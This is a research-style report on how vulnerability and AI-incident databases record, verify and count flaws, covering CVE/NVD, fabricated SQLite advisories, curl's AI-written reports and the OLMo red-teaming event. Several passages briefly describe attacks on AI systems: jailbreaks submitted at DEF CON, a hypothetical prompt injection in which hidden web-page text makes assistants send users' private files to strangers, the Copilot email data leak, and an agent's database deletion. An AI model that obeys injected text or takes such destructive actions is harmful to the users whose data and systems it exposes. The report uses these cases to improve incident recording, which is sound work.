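Somebody will spend time on the alert for version 2, which is a false alarm. If a company fixes high-severity flaws within a week and medium ones within three months, its deadline for fixing version 5 will depend on which scanner it uses. A scanner that reads both databases needs a rule for conflicts. Taking the longer version list and the higher score is cautious, but it repeats every exaggeration in either database.

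Missing product names can delay an alert by days. In July 2025 a user of the scanner Grype noticed that a flaw in the Apache web server, published on 10 July, did not appear in daily scans until 15 July. The user thought the scanner had been waiting for a severity score. A reply in the forum thread *CVE reported until CVSS Score was set* (2025) explained that Grype needs product names, and that its maintainers had added them the day before because the NVD was too slow to supply them.

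In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven vulnerability scanners on 48 containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs. The scanners' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings. The two most similar scanners, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of their combined findings, and some pairs shared none. Of the factors the team tested, the choice of databases mattered most. The more two scanners' databases overlapped, the more their findings did, with a correlation of 0.88. A scanner could also give different results for a container and for a list of components it had made from that container, so bad records were not the only problem.

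*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) removed that last difficulty by giving five tools the exact names and versions of 430 software packages. The tools found between 61% and 96% of 1,000 known cases. Mandl and colleagues took their answer key from a single database, OSV, so a low result may mean that a tool relies on other sources, not that it is wrong. Tools also differ in whether they count test releases as part of an affected version range.

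### Effects on research

Wrong version data can change a study's findings. In the NVD's data, nearly all of Chrome's flaws dated from version 1, and that share stayed the same from one version to the next. With the corrected version lists, Nguyen and Massacci found that the share declined, as one would expect when programmers write new code with new mistakes.

Disagreements between databases can also make prediction models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues retrained a published language model that predicts CVSS metrics from a flaw's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's records. On records from the security company Wordfence, its accuracy in predicting whether an attack requires action by the victim was about 40% below the published figure. Wordfence and the NVD often rate this metric differently, so a model that perfectly predicts one organisation's ratings could still fail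 on the other's.

The same team read 100 papers that mention CVSS, all from leading security and software engineering conferences between 2021 and 2025. They judged that scoring differences could substantially affect the results of 25 of them.

### Why the databases differ, and where more staff would help

In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) names two main obstacles for any vulnerability database. Analysis takes time, which is mainly a matter of team size, and the work never ends. Staff shortages explain late and empty records well, but they only partly explain contradictory ones, which have at least five causes.

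**Copying errors.** For two of the vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues discussed with CNAs, somebody had submitted wrong or incomplete data to the CVE system, so the NVD's analysts scored each flaw from a faulty description. With more analysts, the NVD would catch some of these errors by checking the company's own advisory. Fixing GitHub's missing credits instead requires a change to its export software, which users have been requesting since January 2023.

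When one database copies from another, their agreement is also weak evidence that a detail is correct. The NVD derives all its records from the CVE list, so a detail that appears in both may come from a single source.

Databases also disagree because they list the same product under different names. A shared identifier would help more than extra staff, who could merge the existing variants but would face new ones as companies bought and renamed one another. Open-source packages already have a shared identifier, which OSV uses: the name under which a public registry distributes them. Commercial products often have no equivalent.

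Databases can score the same flaw differently because they follow different rules. The NVD's analysts assume the worst when a description leaves something out. When they raised one of VulDB's damage ratings for CVE-2026-8112, they gave the reason "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed". Hiring more analysts would not resolve such disagreements, because they would apply the same rule. Fuller descriptions would help. So would an agreed rule for flaws that an attacker can exploit in several ways, since one scorer may rate the most damaging route and another may combine them all.

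**Honest differences of judgement.** Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out a real attack on runC, a program that starts containers, to score the flaw it used. The formula turns the various sets of metrics into these scores:

| Source | Difficulty of attack | Access needed beforehand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
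| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts reached the same score while disagreeing about two metrics, so matching scores don't always mean agreement. When assessments differ, more than one may be right. For example, a company that distributes Linux with extra protections switched on can fairly rate an attack as harder on its own systems. More staff would not remove such differences, and participants in Wunder and colleagues' study gave scores that differed from their own nine months earlier. It is more useful to keep each score with its source and the reason for it.

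A correction made in one database may not reach the others. Grype's maintainers added the missing product names for the Apache flaw to their own data, but this didn't help users of scanners that rely only on the NVD. Syed found six advisories on GitHub whose CVE identifiers had no matching record in the official CVE service. Staff can find and fix such gaps by hand, but the NVD's decision to stop routinely rechecking modified records has probably made them worse. Automatic links between databases would take less work for simple corrections, although someone would still have to decide what to do when two sources have both changed.

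Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the disagreements. The twelve cases that Zhang and colleagues worked through most often involved descriptions with little detail or facts that only the CNA knew, but they chose those cases as illustrations.

### The same errors in AI records

An AI incident record that names only "ChatGPT" as the system that failed is like a CVE record with no version list. The missing version is often harder to fill in, because a company can replace the model behind a hosted service without renaming the product, and a journalist may be unable to find out which model a user had. When no source gives the version, extra editors cannot supply it, but they can enter it as "unknown" and record the date of the failure, which the company could later match to a version. Chrome's records show the risk of filling such a gap with "all earlier versions".

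Databases will also disagree about names. One may file an incident under Facebook and another under Meta. A failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot could appear under Microsoft, Copilot or the company that built the underlying model. Separate fields for the developer, the product and the model would prevent some of these mismatches.

Readers can't interpret a severity of "high" without knowing the scale. An editor using a scale based on actual harm might rate the bear-repellent accident as moderate, since nobody died, while one who followed the NVD's habit of assuming the worst might rate it as potentially fatal. Both ratings are defensible, but they belong in separate fields. Even people using the same scale will sometimes choose different labels.

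Date formats can create false precision. Software that requires a full date may turn "March 2024" in an AIAAIC entry into 1 March 2024. Anyone who uses that date to calculate the delay between harm and publication could be wrong by up to a month, or by up to a year if the entry gives only the year.

Some details could be lost when one database imports another's records, as the credits were. If another database imported the AIID's records into a format that could not mark a harm as "alleged" or "near", it would record a close call as an accident.

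Copying may be a bigger danger for AI incidents than for software flaws, because news outlets reprint one another's stories, as seems to have happened with the early count from the warehouse accident. When articles disagree about an event's label, AIM uses the most common label, so ten reprints of one mistaken story can override a single corrected one.

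## Checking reports before they become records

The conflicting records described above concern real flaws, but if nobody checks the reports, a database can also publish records of flaws that never existed.

A database can mistakenly accept a false report or reject a true one. Users eventually notice many of the false reports, because they waste time on them, and they complain. People rarely find out about wrongly rejected reports, because the reporter usually gives up and the database publishes nothing. Complaints therefore tend to push a database towards stricter checks, whether or not it needs them.

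Writing a convincing report used to take hours, which kept many careless reporters away. A language model can now write one in a minute, but checking it still takes an expert's time. If each check takes an hour, finding a genuine report takes an average of two hours when half of all reports are genuine, and twenty hours when only one in twenty is.

A flood of false reports also makes the database less accurate, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose they catch 95% of false reports and wrongly reject 5% of genuine ones:

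| | Before | After false reports rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports received | 100 | 100 |
| False reports received | 900 | 9,000 |
| Genuine reports admitted | 95 | 95 |
| False reports admitted | 45 | 450 |
| Share of new records that are false | 32% | 83% |

To bring the share back down to 32%, the reviewers would have to catch 99.5% of false reports while reading nine times as many. Stricter rules might achieve that, but they would probably reject more of the genuine ones too.

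### Invented flaws in SQLite

In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository held 55 advisories, each describing a software flaw. Many concerned SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted that some of the advisories had already become official CVE records.

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog tested six of the reported SQLite flaws. JFrog's researchers read the source code of the versions named in the advisories, compiled it and ran the advisories' test commands. None of the commands caused a crash, and three failed before reaching the supposedly flawed code. One advisory located the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added only after releasing the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706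 lines.

JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories were invented and one described a real bug. It gave details for only six, but others reached similar conclusions. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, reported that a random sample contained no valid advisories (Hipp, 2026, in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*).

The false reports got past five points at which somebody could have stopped them:

1. **Submission.** Anyone can request a CVE identifier through MITRE's public form. The requester has to name the affected product, categorise the problem and state a good-faith belief that it is real. Berger points out that MITRE does not verify who is asking.
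2. **Assignment.** SQLite is not a CNA, so MITRE handled the requests as the "CNA of last resort". MITRE undertakes to look for reasonable evidence of a flaw "to the extent practical". A CVE record must also link to a public description of the flaw, but these records linked to the advisories themselves, so the claims served as their own evidence.
3. **Contact with the developers.** Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should try to notify the product's supplier. A CNA of last resort may skip this to save resources, and Hipp says that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. The CVE Program already allowed this exemption in July and kept it when it revised the rules in August.
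4. **Enrichment.** The NVD showed three of the six flaws as critical and three as high, and CISA agreed with the critical ratings. Berger argues that NVD analysts used to catch bad records before the slowdown of 2024. That is doubtful, because they had scored flaws from faulty descriptions before, and scoring does not involve running the test commands.
5. **Distribution.** Red Hat, which distributes Linux, gave one flaw the maximum score of 10.0. A day later it had cut the score to 7.6, which still treated the flaw as real.

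Checking the code was enough to expose the problem. On 28 July, in *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, Nair (2026) asked the people who package SQLite for the Fedora operating system to check one of the flaws. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev replied that it and another were "completely bogus" because the version named did not yet contain the code. MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. It appears to have withdrawn all of them, including any for the one real bug.

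Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that most CNAs that handle other people's software trust the people who report flaws. They often lack the money or equipment to reproduce a flaw. The CVE Program's rules also favour accepting doubtful reports. If a CNA cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under a common name. This rule is sensible when doubtful reports are rare, but someone who produces dozens of them could get identifiers for many.

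### Genuine flaws in bulk

SQLite's developers could not safely ignore AI-assisted bug reports. After releasing a new version in April 2026, they received a rush of them and had to issue three patch releases, one of which mostly fixed bugs that AI had found (Voss summarises the release notes).

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, tried several ways to keep out worthless AI-written reports, according to the news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

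Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that reports to curl were better than ever and arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. About 15 to 16% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts. The end of payments may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each change contributed.

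Even good reports need a lot of sorting. Curl's developers reviewed 45 findings from one AI tool and classed five (11%) as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. Stenberg (2026) concluded that such reports are of high quality but far too often present bugs as vulnerabilities. Most of these findings were real bugs in the wrong category, unlike the SQLite advisories, which described code that did not exist. An AI flaw database will need a way to redirect misclassified reports without treating their senders as frauds.

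In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month to give its developers a rest. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency followed. But a pause blocks true reports as well as false ones. In October the project was preparing fixes for 22 real vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by several weeks. A month's pause would be a bigger problem for a database that people use to count incidents, because the gap could look like a fall in harm.

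### What the AI Incident Database checks

Anyone can submit a link to the AIID, but most submissions come from a small group. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, an average of about 40 each. The database held only a quarter as many incidents as submissions, but one incident can have many reports, so this ratio doesn't show how many submissions editors rejected.

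Editors first decide whether an event is an AI incident. They then establish when the harm began, who developed and deployed the system, and whom it harmed. In *Editor's Story* (2023), by Atherton, Lam and colleagues, one editor says the most important challenge is deciding whether something is an incident. Others describe the research needed when an article covers only part of a larger story.

The editors depend on journalists to have checked that the event happened, since they do not rerun the AI system and usually could not. Relying on journalists protects the AIID from the trick that worked on MITRE, unless a submitter can also supply the news article. That protection is weakening. The AIID's Incident 680, for example, concerns a Russia-linked website that used AI to alter or produce at least 19,000 deceptive articles. Editors can limit the danger by checking whether an unfamiliar outlet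 has named staff and whether anyone else has independently confirmed the story. AIM has no editor to make these checks, so it is less protected, although it writes its summaries from articles in highly ranked outlets.

### The OLMo exercise

Flaw databases cannot rely on journalists in the same way because many flaws never make the news, so someone has to judge the evidence directly. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tried this with its language model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 in rewards.

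The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. To give participants something to test, they published deliberately ambitious documentation for OLMo and WildGuard, a companion program meant to block harmful requests and answers. A panel then judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

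The panel did the easiest checks first and gave a report a full review only if it passed them. It returned most reports to their authors at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The panel most often rejected a report because it gave one example of a known kind of failure rather than evidence of a systematic problem.

A single example proves much less about a language model than about ordinary software, because a model's answers vary. If a model fails 1% of the time, somebody who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The panel needed to know how many attempts had produced no failure, so the event's software logged every prompt and answer. Participants could not hide those attempts, but spot checks still found several reports whose data contradicted their arguments.

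Rewards changed what people sent in. Some participants grew frustrated when the panel rejected single examples, so the organisers began paying $50 for interesting ones and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then sent in many jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer disliked both decisions but kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

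The reports led to corrections. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the institute changed the documentation to rule out that use. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that WildGuard was running with a more permissive setting than the panel had expected. But McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if the panel had not been able to work through problems with participants in person. A database that collects reports through a web form cannot offer that to thousands of strangers.

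### What a flaw report should contain

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The number of required fields ranged from four on one of OpenAI's forms to as many as 20 on CISA's, with seven on the AIID's. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details.

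Taken together, the survey and the OLMo exercise support asking for:

- the model, its version, the website or product through which the reporter used it, and the place and date (a hosted model can change overnight);
- the documented claim or policy that the behaviour breaks;
- every prompt and answer from the test, including those where the system behaved properly;
- whether anyone has already suffered harm, and who else could;
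- whether somebody could exploit the flaw on purpose;
- whether the flaw is already public.

Few reporters will fill in all of this. Longpre and colleagues built a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It shows the others only when a reporter's earlier answers make them relevant. After trials with security researchers, they added "unknown" options. They have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up sorting. The form can also send one report to many developers and databases at once, which saves reporters from entering it repeatedly but would make a fabricated report just as easy to spread.

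### What each safeguard costs an honest newcomer

Requiring more fields would not have stopped the SQLite advisories, which already had version numbers, line numbers and test commands. A language model can easily fill in such details, while a person harmed by a chatbot may not know which version they were using. Evidence is useful only if somebody compares it with a source that the reporter does not control, such as the program's code or an independent news article. Searching SQLite's code for the functions named in the advisories would have taken minutes. The Agent Incident Registry applies a similar rule to incidents by requiring a source its curators can fetch. This disadvantages people whose evidence is private or whose story no outlet covered.

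A test that the database's editors can rerun is much stronger evidence, and it should be the normal way to verify a flaw report. Preparing one takes time and technical skill, and the reporter sometimes has to pay for access to the model. A true report may also fail the test because the company has since changed the model, so editors should ask questions when a rerun fails. Some evidence is illegal to hold. Longpre and colleagues found that few forms give guidance on reporting AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and their own form directs such reports to the proper authorities instead of accepting them.

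Reputation systems save reviewers the most work. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the OLMo reports, uses people's records to decide which tiers of work they can access. The AIID does something similar informally, since half its active editors in 2023 had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents. But curl's banned reporters could return under new names, so a reputation system works only if it gives new accounts little trust. The burden then falls entirely on newcomers, and most heavily on victims, who may only ever have one incident to report. MITRE plans a faster route for requests from verified suppliers, which could help companies while outside researchers wait.

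Quarantine is easier on newcomers because it delays their reports without rejecting them. The database publishes an entry as "unverified", leaves it out of all counts and marks it for automated tools to ignore. One week would probably have been enough for SQLite, since outsiders exposed the false records within days. They could do this because the records were public, so a hidden queue would have worked less well. Quarantine also delays genuine urgent warnings, and an entry that nobody reviews is in effect rejected, so each entry needs a review deadline and an editor responsible for it.

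Automated screening puts no burden on reporters if it checks the right thing. JFrog ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, which labelled them as AI-generated. At curl, the same method would also have flagged nearly every genuine report, and it would penalise people who use AI to write in a second language. Checking the claims themselves is more promising. Hipp relays that the Linux company SUSE gave many of the SQLite records to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which classified them as fabricated. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a program that labelled everything fabricated would have been right about 54 of the 55 advisories. A proper test would need many genuine reports mixed in with the fabricated ones.

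The best combination for an AI database is probably a short form open to everyone, a quick automated comparison with outside sources, and a public quarantine for reports that remain uncertain. Editors can then save full reruns for serious flaws. Rejected reporters should get a reason, as they do under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and a chance to reply. Every few months, a second editor should re-examine a random sample of rejections, and the database should publish the error rate. If the second editor would have accepted 10 out of 200, about 5% of rejections are wrong, and the editors can decide whether their checks have become too strict.

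## Deciding what counts as one incident or one flaw

After accepting a report, an editor has to decide whether it belongs to an existing record or needs a new one. Finding duplicates, by hand or with software, requires a definition of what one record represents.

Two of the AIID's records on Tesla's driver-assistance systems differ in scope. Incident 434 is a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly, while Incident 711 is a US government investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Suppose an editor receives an article about one of those fatal accidents. If each record stands for one crash, the editor should create a new record for the article and split Incident 711 into a dozen or more. If a record covers one faulty system, the article is another report on Incident 711. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from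 the AI Incident Database*, point out that reports of such accidents often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another.

Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families' children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AIID counts all of this as one incident, Incident 101, but it could equally count one incident per family. Paeth and colleagues add that it is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, or when the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues list both setting an incident's boundaries and counting repeats as open problems.

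### How CVE counts vulnerabilities

The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities by how developers would fix them. Two problems should have separate identifiers if developers could fix one without fixing the other. If one fault can happen only because of another, they share one identifier. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED* (2026) shows that in January 2026 GitHub refused an identifier to an advisory that described more than one vulnerability. GitHub told the requester to write a separate advisory for each vulnerability that developers could fix independently.

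A flaw can also affect several products. If they are vulnerable because of shared code, they share one identifier. If each company wrote its own faulty code, each product should get a separate identifier.

CNAs are often unsure how many identifiers to assign, and the default rules for these cases can lower or raise the total. A CNA should assign one identifier if it cannot tell whether two problems need separate fixes, but two if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code.

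Counting one flaw per fix suits the people who patch software, because each record gives them one thing to repair. But the count doesn't reflect how many victims a flaw has had. A vulnerability that attackers have used on a million machines counts once, as does one that nobody has attacked.

Other security organisations count differently because they do different work. CERT/CC, a US centre that helps companies coordinate the release of fixes, sometimes splits a single vulnerability into several cases. According to its *Case Splitting and Merging*, this can happen when the affected products get their fixes through different suppliers. CERT/CC's caseload measures coordination work, so it would be a poor count of flaws.

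### Incidents, issues and variants

An AI system can cause harm far faster than editors can record it. After an update in late December 2025, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and minors, and TIME cited an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image had its own record, one hour of images would have needed more than four times as many records as the AIID had accumulated by spring 2026.

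The AIID's editors had seen this coming. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three kinds of entry:

- an *incident* is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm;
- an *issue* is an alleged harm by an AI system that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected;
- a *variant* is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

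The proposal's main example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none described the software misidentifying a Palestinian, so they did not qualify as an incident and stayed in the review queue. The proposal would classify them as an issue. The first known misidentification would be an incident, and each later one would be a variant, which needs much less editing.

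Even here the count depends on what an editor regards as harm. If the surveillance itself violates people's rights, an incident occurred before anyone was misidentified. McGregor and colleagues considered this view but noted that human guards might cause similar harm without the software.

Variants also need identifiers so people can cite a particular event. The proposed format lists the database, then the incident, then the variant, so "AIID:101.3" would be the third variant of Incident 101. Older citations with a single number would still work.

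Requiring cases to have the same causes is the weak point, because journalists seldom know why an AI system failed and companies often don't publish the reason. Two chatbots can give similar dangerous advice for different reasons, and an editor who has only the transcripts can't tell whether the reasons differ. It would be safer to group such cases provisionally and record that the cause is unknown.

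Press coverage also affects how editors group events. Paeth and colleagues describe one record for a Russian disinformation operation across Latin America, which must have included many separate pieces of content. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own record because it received enough coverage. The AIID has since planned to align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which would remove a difference in vocabulary but not this difference in how events are counted.

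### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) records both harms and weaknesses, so its curators needed rules for both. Kumar and colleagues used sources ranging from security advisories to court records, and these often covered the same event. They used shared identifiers, quotations, dates and similar titles to flag possible duplicates, and a curator reviewed each one. This reduced 602 candidates to 487 records.

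A record can stand for an event, an attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. Several reports of the same event share one record. A campaign also gets one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves. If somebody discloses a vulnerability and attackers later use it, the attack gets a separate record only if it has its own source and requires a separate judgment about whether anyone was harmed.

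Each record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit database deletion. The curators never reuse an identifier, so an old citation cannot point to the wrong event.

The curators also require each record to have a source they can retrieve and quote, and they excluded 52 leads that had none. They prefer accounts from the company, researcher, court or regulator concerned, but for 30 records they relied on secondary reports and marked their confidence as medium.

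Requiring a source prevents curators from recording untraceable rumours. But a source only proves that somebody made a claim, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. An invented advisory like those about SQLite could meet the requirement, because it has an address and plenty of quotable sentences.

The most useful feature of AIR is its separation of realised harm from demonstrated capability. A record counts as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence. A separate field records how the event became public:

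| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The two fields usually match, but the exceptions justify keeping both. In one demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, so the curators classed it as realised harm.

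The table also shows why the overall share of harmful events, 38%, is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would have been 27%, even though the amount of harm was the same.

A second person reviewed all 487 AIR records but could see the first curator's labels, so nobody knows how often two people would agree when labeling independently. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry collects.

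### One attack under three sets of rules

An imaginary attack illustrates the differences. In February, a researcher shows that hidden text on a web page can make AI assistants send a user's private files to a stranger. The trick works on assistants from three companies, which trained their models separately and share no code. In March, attackers use it in one campaign that affects 200 people, including customers of all three companies. The companies fix the problem in April. In June, an update to one assistant makes the trick work again, and a new campaign affects 50 more people.

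If every case becomes known and editors follow the rules closely, the running totals are:

| Rules | End of February | End of March | End of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | 3 vulnerabilities | 3 vulnerabilities | 3 or 4 vulnerabilities |
| AIID | 1 issue, no incidents | 3 incidents, 197 variants | 3 incidents and 247 variants, or 4 and 246 |
| AIR | 1 record | 2 records | 3 records |

CVE's total does not change in March because the attacks create no new flaw. It may change in June. The rules don't directly cover a working fix that a later update undoes. The closest case they cover is an incomplete fix that leaves a product insecure, for which CNAs can use either the old identifier or a new one.

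Under the AIID's definitions, there are three incidents in March because a variant must involve the same AI system. The June attacks add another incident only if editors decide the updated assistant is a different system. AIR has one record for the researcher's disclosure and one for each campaign.

The AIID's incidents and variants add up to the 250 victims only because this example assumes that every case becomes known. If journalists had described only 12 of the victims, including some from each company, there would be three incidents and nine variants. And if newspapers had covered the March campaign as a single story, the AIID's editors might well have made it a single incident.

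The best choice for an AI database is to keep one record for each flaw and a linked record for each campaign or event, with a field for the estimated number of people harmed. If three flaws harm 250 people, for example, an engineer can then count the flaws to fix and a regulator can count the victims.

### The same flaw in another model or version

CVE's test of shared code works well for ordinary software but less well for AI models. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can identify which ones contain a particular flaw.

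Two products that send their questions to the same hosted model share one flaw if the fault lies in that model. The decision is harder when a company takes an open model and trains it further. The new model starts with the same weights, but the extra training may have removed the flaw or made it worse, so somebody has to test the new model before adding it to the flaw's record.

A jailbreak that works on several separately trained models should usually get one flaw record per model. The models may share the weakness because they were trained on similar data, but each has to be fixed separately. A shared label for the technique would connect the records. Without it, developers of a new model might not realise they should test for the jailbreak.

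Flaws that disappear and return are even harder to count, because hosted models change without notice and their answers vary even when the model stays the same. A flaw that affects 1% of answers will not appear in 100 attempts about 37% of the time. A tester could easily declare it fixed, see it again a week later and report it as a new flaw.

It is better to keep one record open for each flaw and add dated test results, including the number of attempts. If the flaw returns for the same reason, the tester adds another result. If developers find a different cause, the editor creates a linked record. Often nobody outside the company will know the cause. In that case, it is sensible to follow CVE's default for uncertain fixes and use a single identifier.

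The CVE record format already allows for some of this. CNAs can identify an affected product by date as well as by version number, and can mark it as "unknown" until someone has investigated. They must add a tag when every known affected product exists only as a hosted service.

### Which AI flaws CVE accepts

Some AI flaws can get a CVE identifier. The rules in force since August 2026 bar a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) from deciding whether to assign one solely because a product uses AI. An older version, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, covered "code-based" entities and the standards behind them, a description that fits model weights awkwardly.

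The flaw still has to be a security problem. The flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data qualifies because it allowed a breach of confidentiality. A language model's biased ratings of a neutral sentence about films would be excluded, since nobody gained access to anything and no security policy was broken.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends partly on its effect. One that makes an agent run an attacker's commands has an ordinary security impact, but one that only makes a chatbot write forbidden text probably does not qualify. Under the rules for CNAs, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally be treated as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most filters for harmful text are inherently imperfect, but the rule does not mention jailbreaks,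 so each CNA has to use its judgement.

AI companies have a lot of influence over what counts as a vulnerability. If a product's supplier decides that something is a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that decision, so a developer could treat jailbreaks of its own model as vulnerabilities with little opposition. The CVE Program must also consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a new kind of "vulnerability-like" problem.

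For now, CVE leaves out most biased, false or dangerous answers that involve no security breach. AIR also excludes audits of biased output and most text-only jailbreaks. A broader AI flaw database is needed to cover these cases. It will need its own counting rules, because CVE's test of whether a flaw is "independently fixable" is of little use when a developer can fix the flaw only by retraining the whole model.

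### What a total can show

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The counting rule adds a fourth:

*records = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported ÷ reported harms per record*

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year and one use in 1,000 causes harm. If 5% of the 1,000 harms reach a database and each record covers five of them, the database gains 10 records. The next year, use doubles, the harm rate halves, and more reporting by journalists brings 10% of harms into the database. There are still 1,000 harms, but the database gains 20 records. A reader who saw only the records would think the problem had doubled.

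Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one question. When people in the US sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations did the chatbot encourage such behaviour or fail to discourage it?

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
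| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

On these estimates, total harm rose while each conversation became safer. The raw counts overstated the rise and did not show the improvement in safety.

The estimates for harm and use are rough. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to all weekly US chatbot users, which they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots responded badly. Those results came from "challenging" conversations, so the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is probably too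 high. The direction of change is more reliable than the totals, but the team's model gave only a 59% probability that use was rising without an increase in harm per use.

The 12 AIID records also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Six concern individual people. Three describe safety tests, which AIR would normally class as demonstrated capability. The other three are broad accounts of a problem, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A language model estimated that the 12 records together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Two of the broad accounts make up more than 99% of that estimate.

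Totals also depend on where editors look, as with the AIID's cluster of records from Kosovo. The database added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026, but Atherton explains that many were for older events that he found by searching media outside the English-speaking world. Charting records by the date they were added would make this extra searching look like a rise in harm. Charting them by the date of harm avoids this, though the most recent months will look too low until late reports arrive.

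One prolific source can matter just as much. Among the AIR records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve realised harm. Excluding the records whose first source was one independent security researcher's website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

### Comparing incidents with news and use

Dividing incidents by some measure of AI activity can correct for growth. The OECD compares entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) with all AI-related events in the news. In a talk at the 2026 AAAI conference, it reported that the number of incidents and hazards was rising while their share of AI events stayed stable. On AIM's web page, the OECD now describes the share as having fallen.

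This is good evidence against treating AIM's rising monthly counts as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. Journalists are writing more about AI in general, so more incidents would appear even if the technology had not changed. But a stable share does not show that harm is stable. If AI news and AI harm both doubled, the share would stay the same. Coverage of a wave of product launches could lower the share without any reduction in harm. The share would track harm per use only if AI news grew in proportion to AI use and journalists stayed equally interested in AI's failures.

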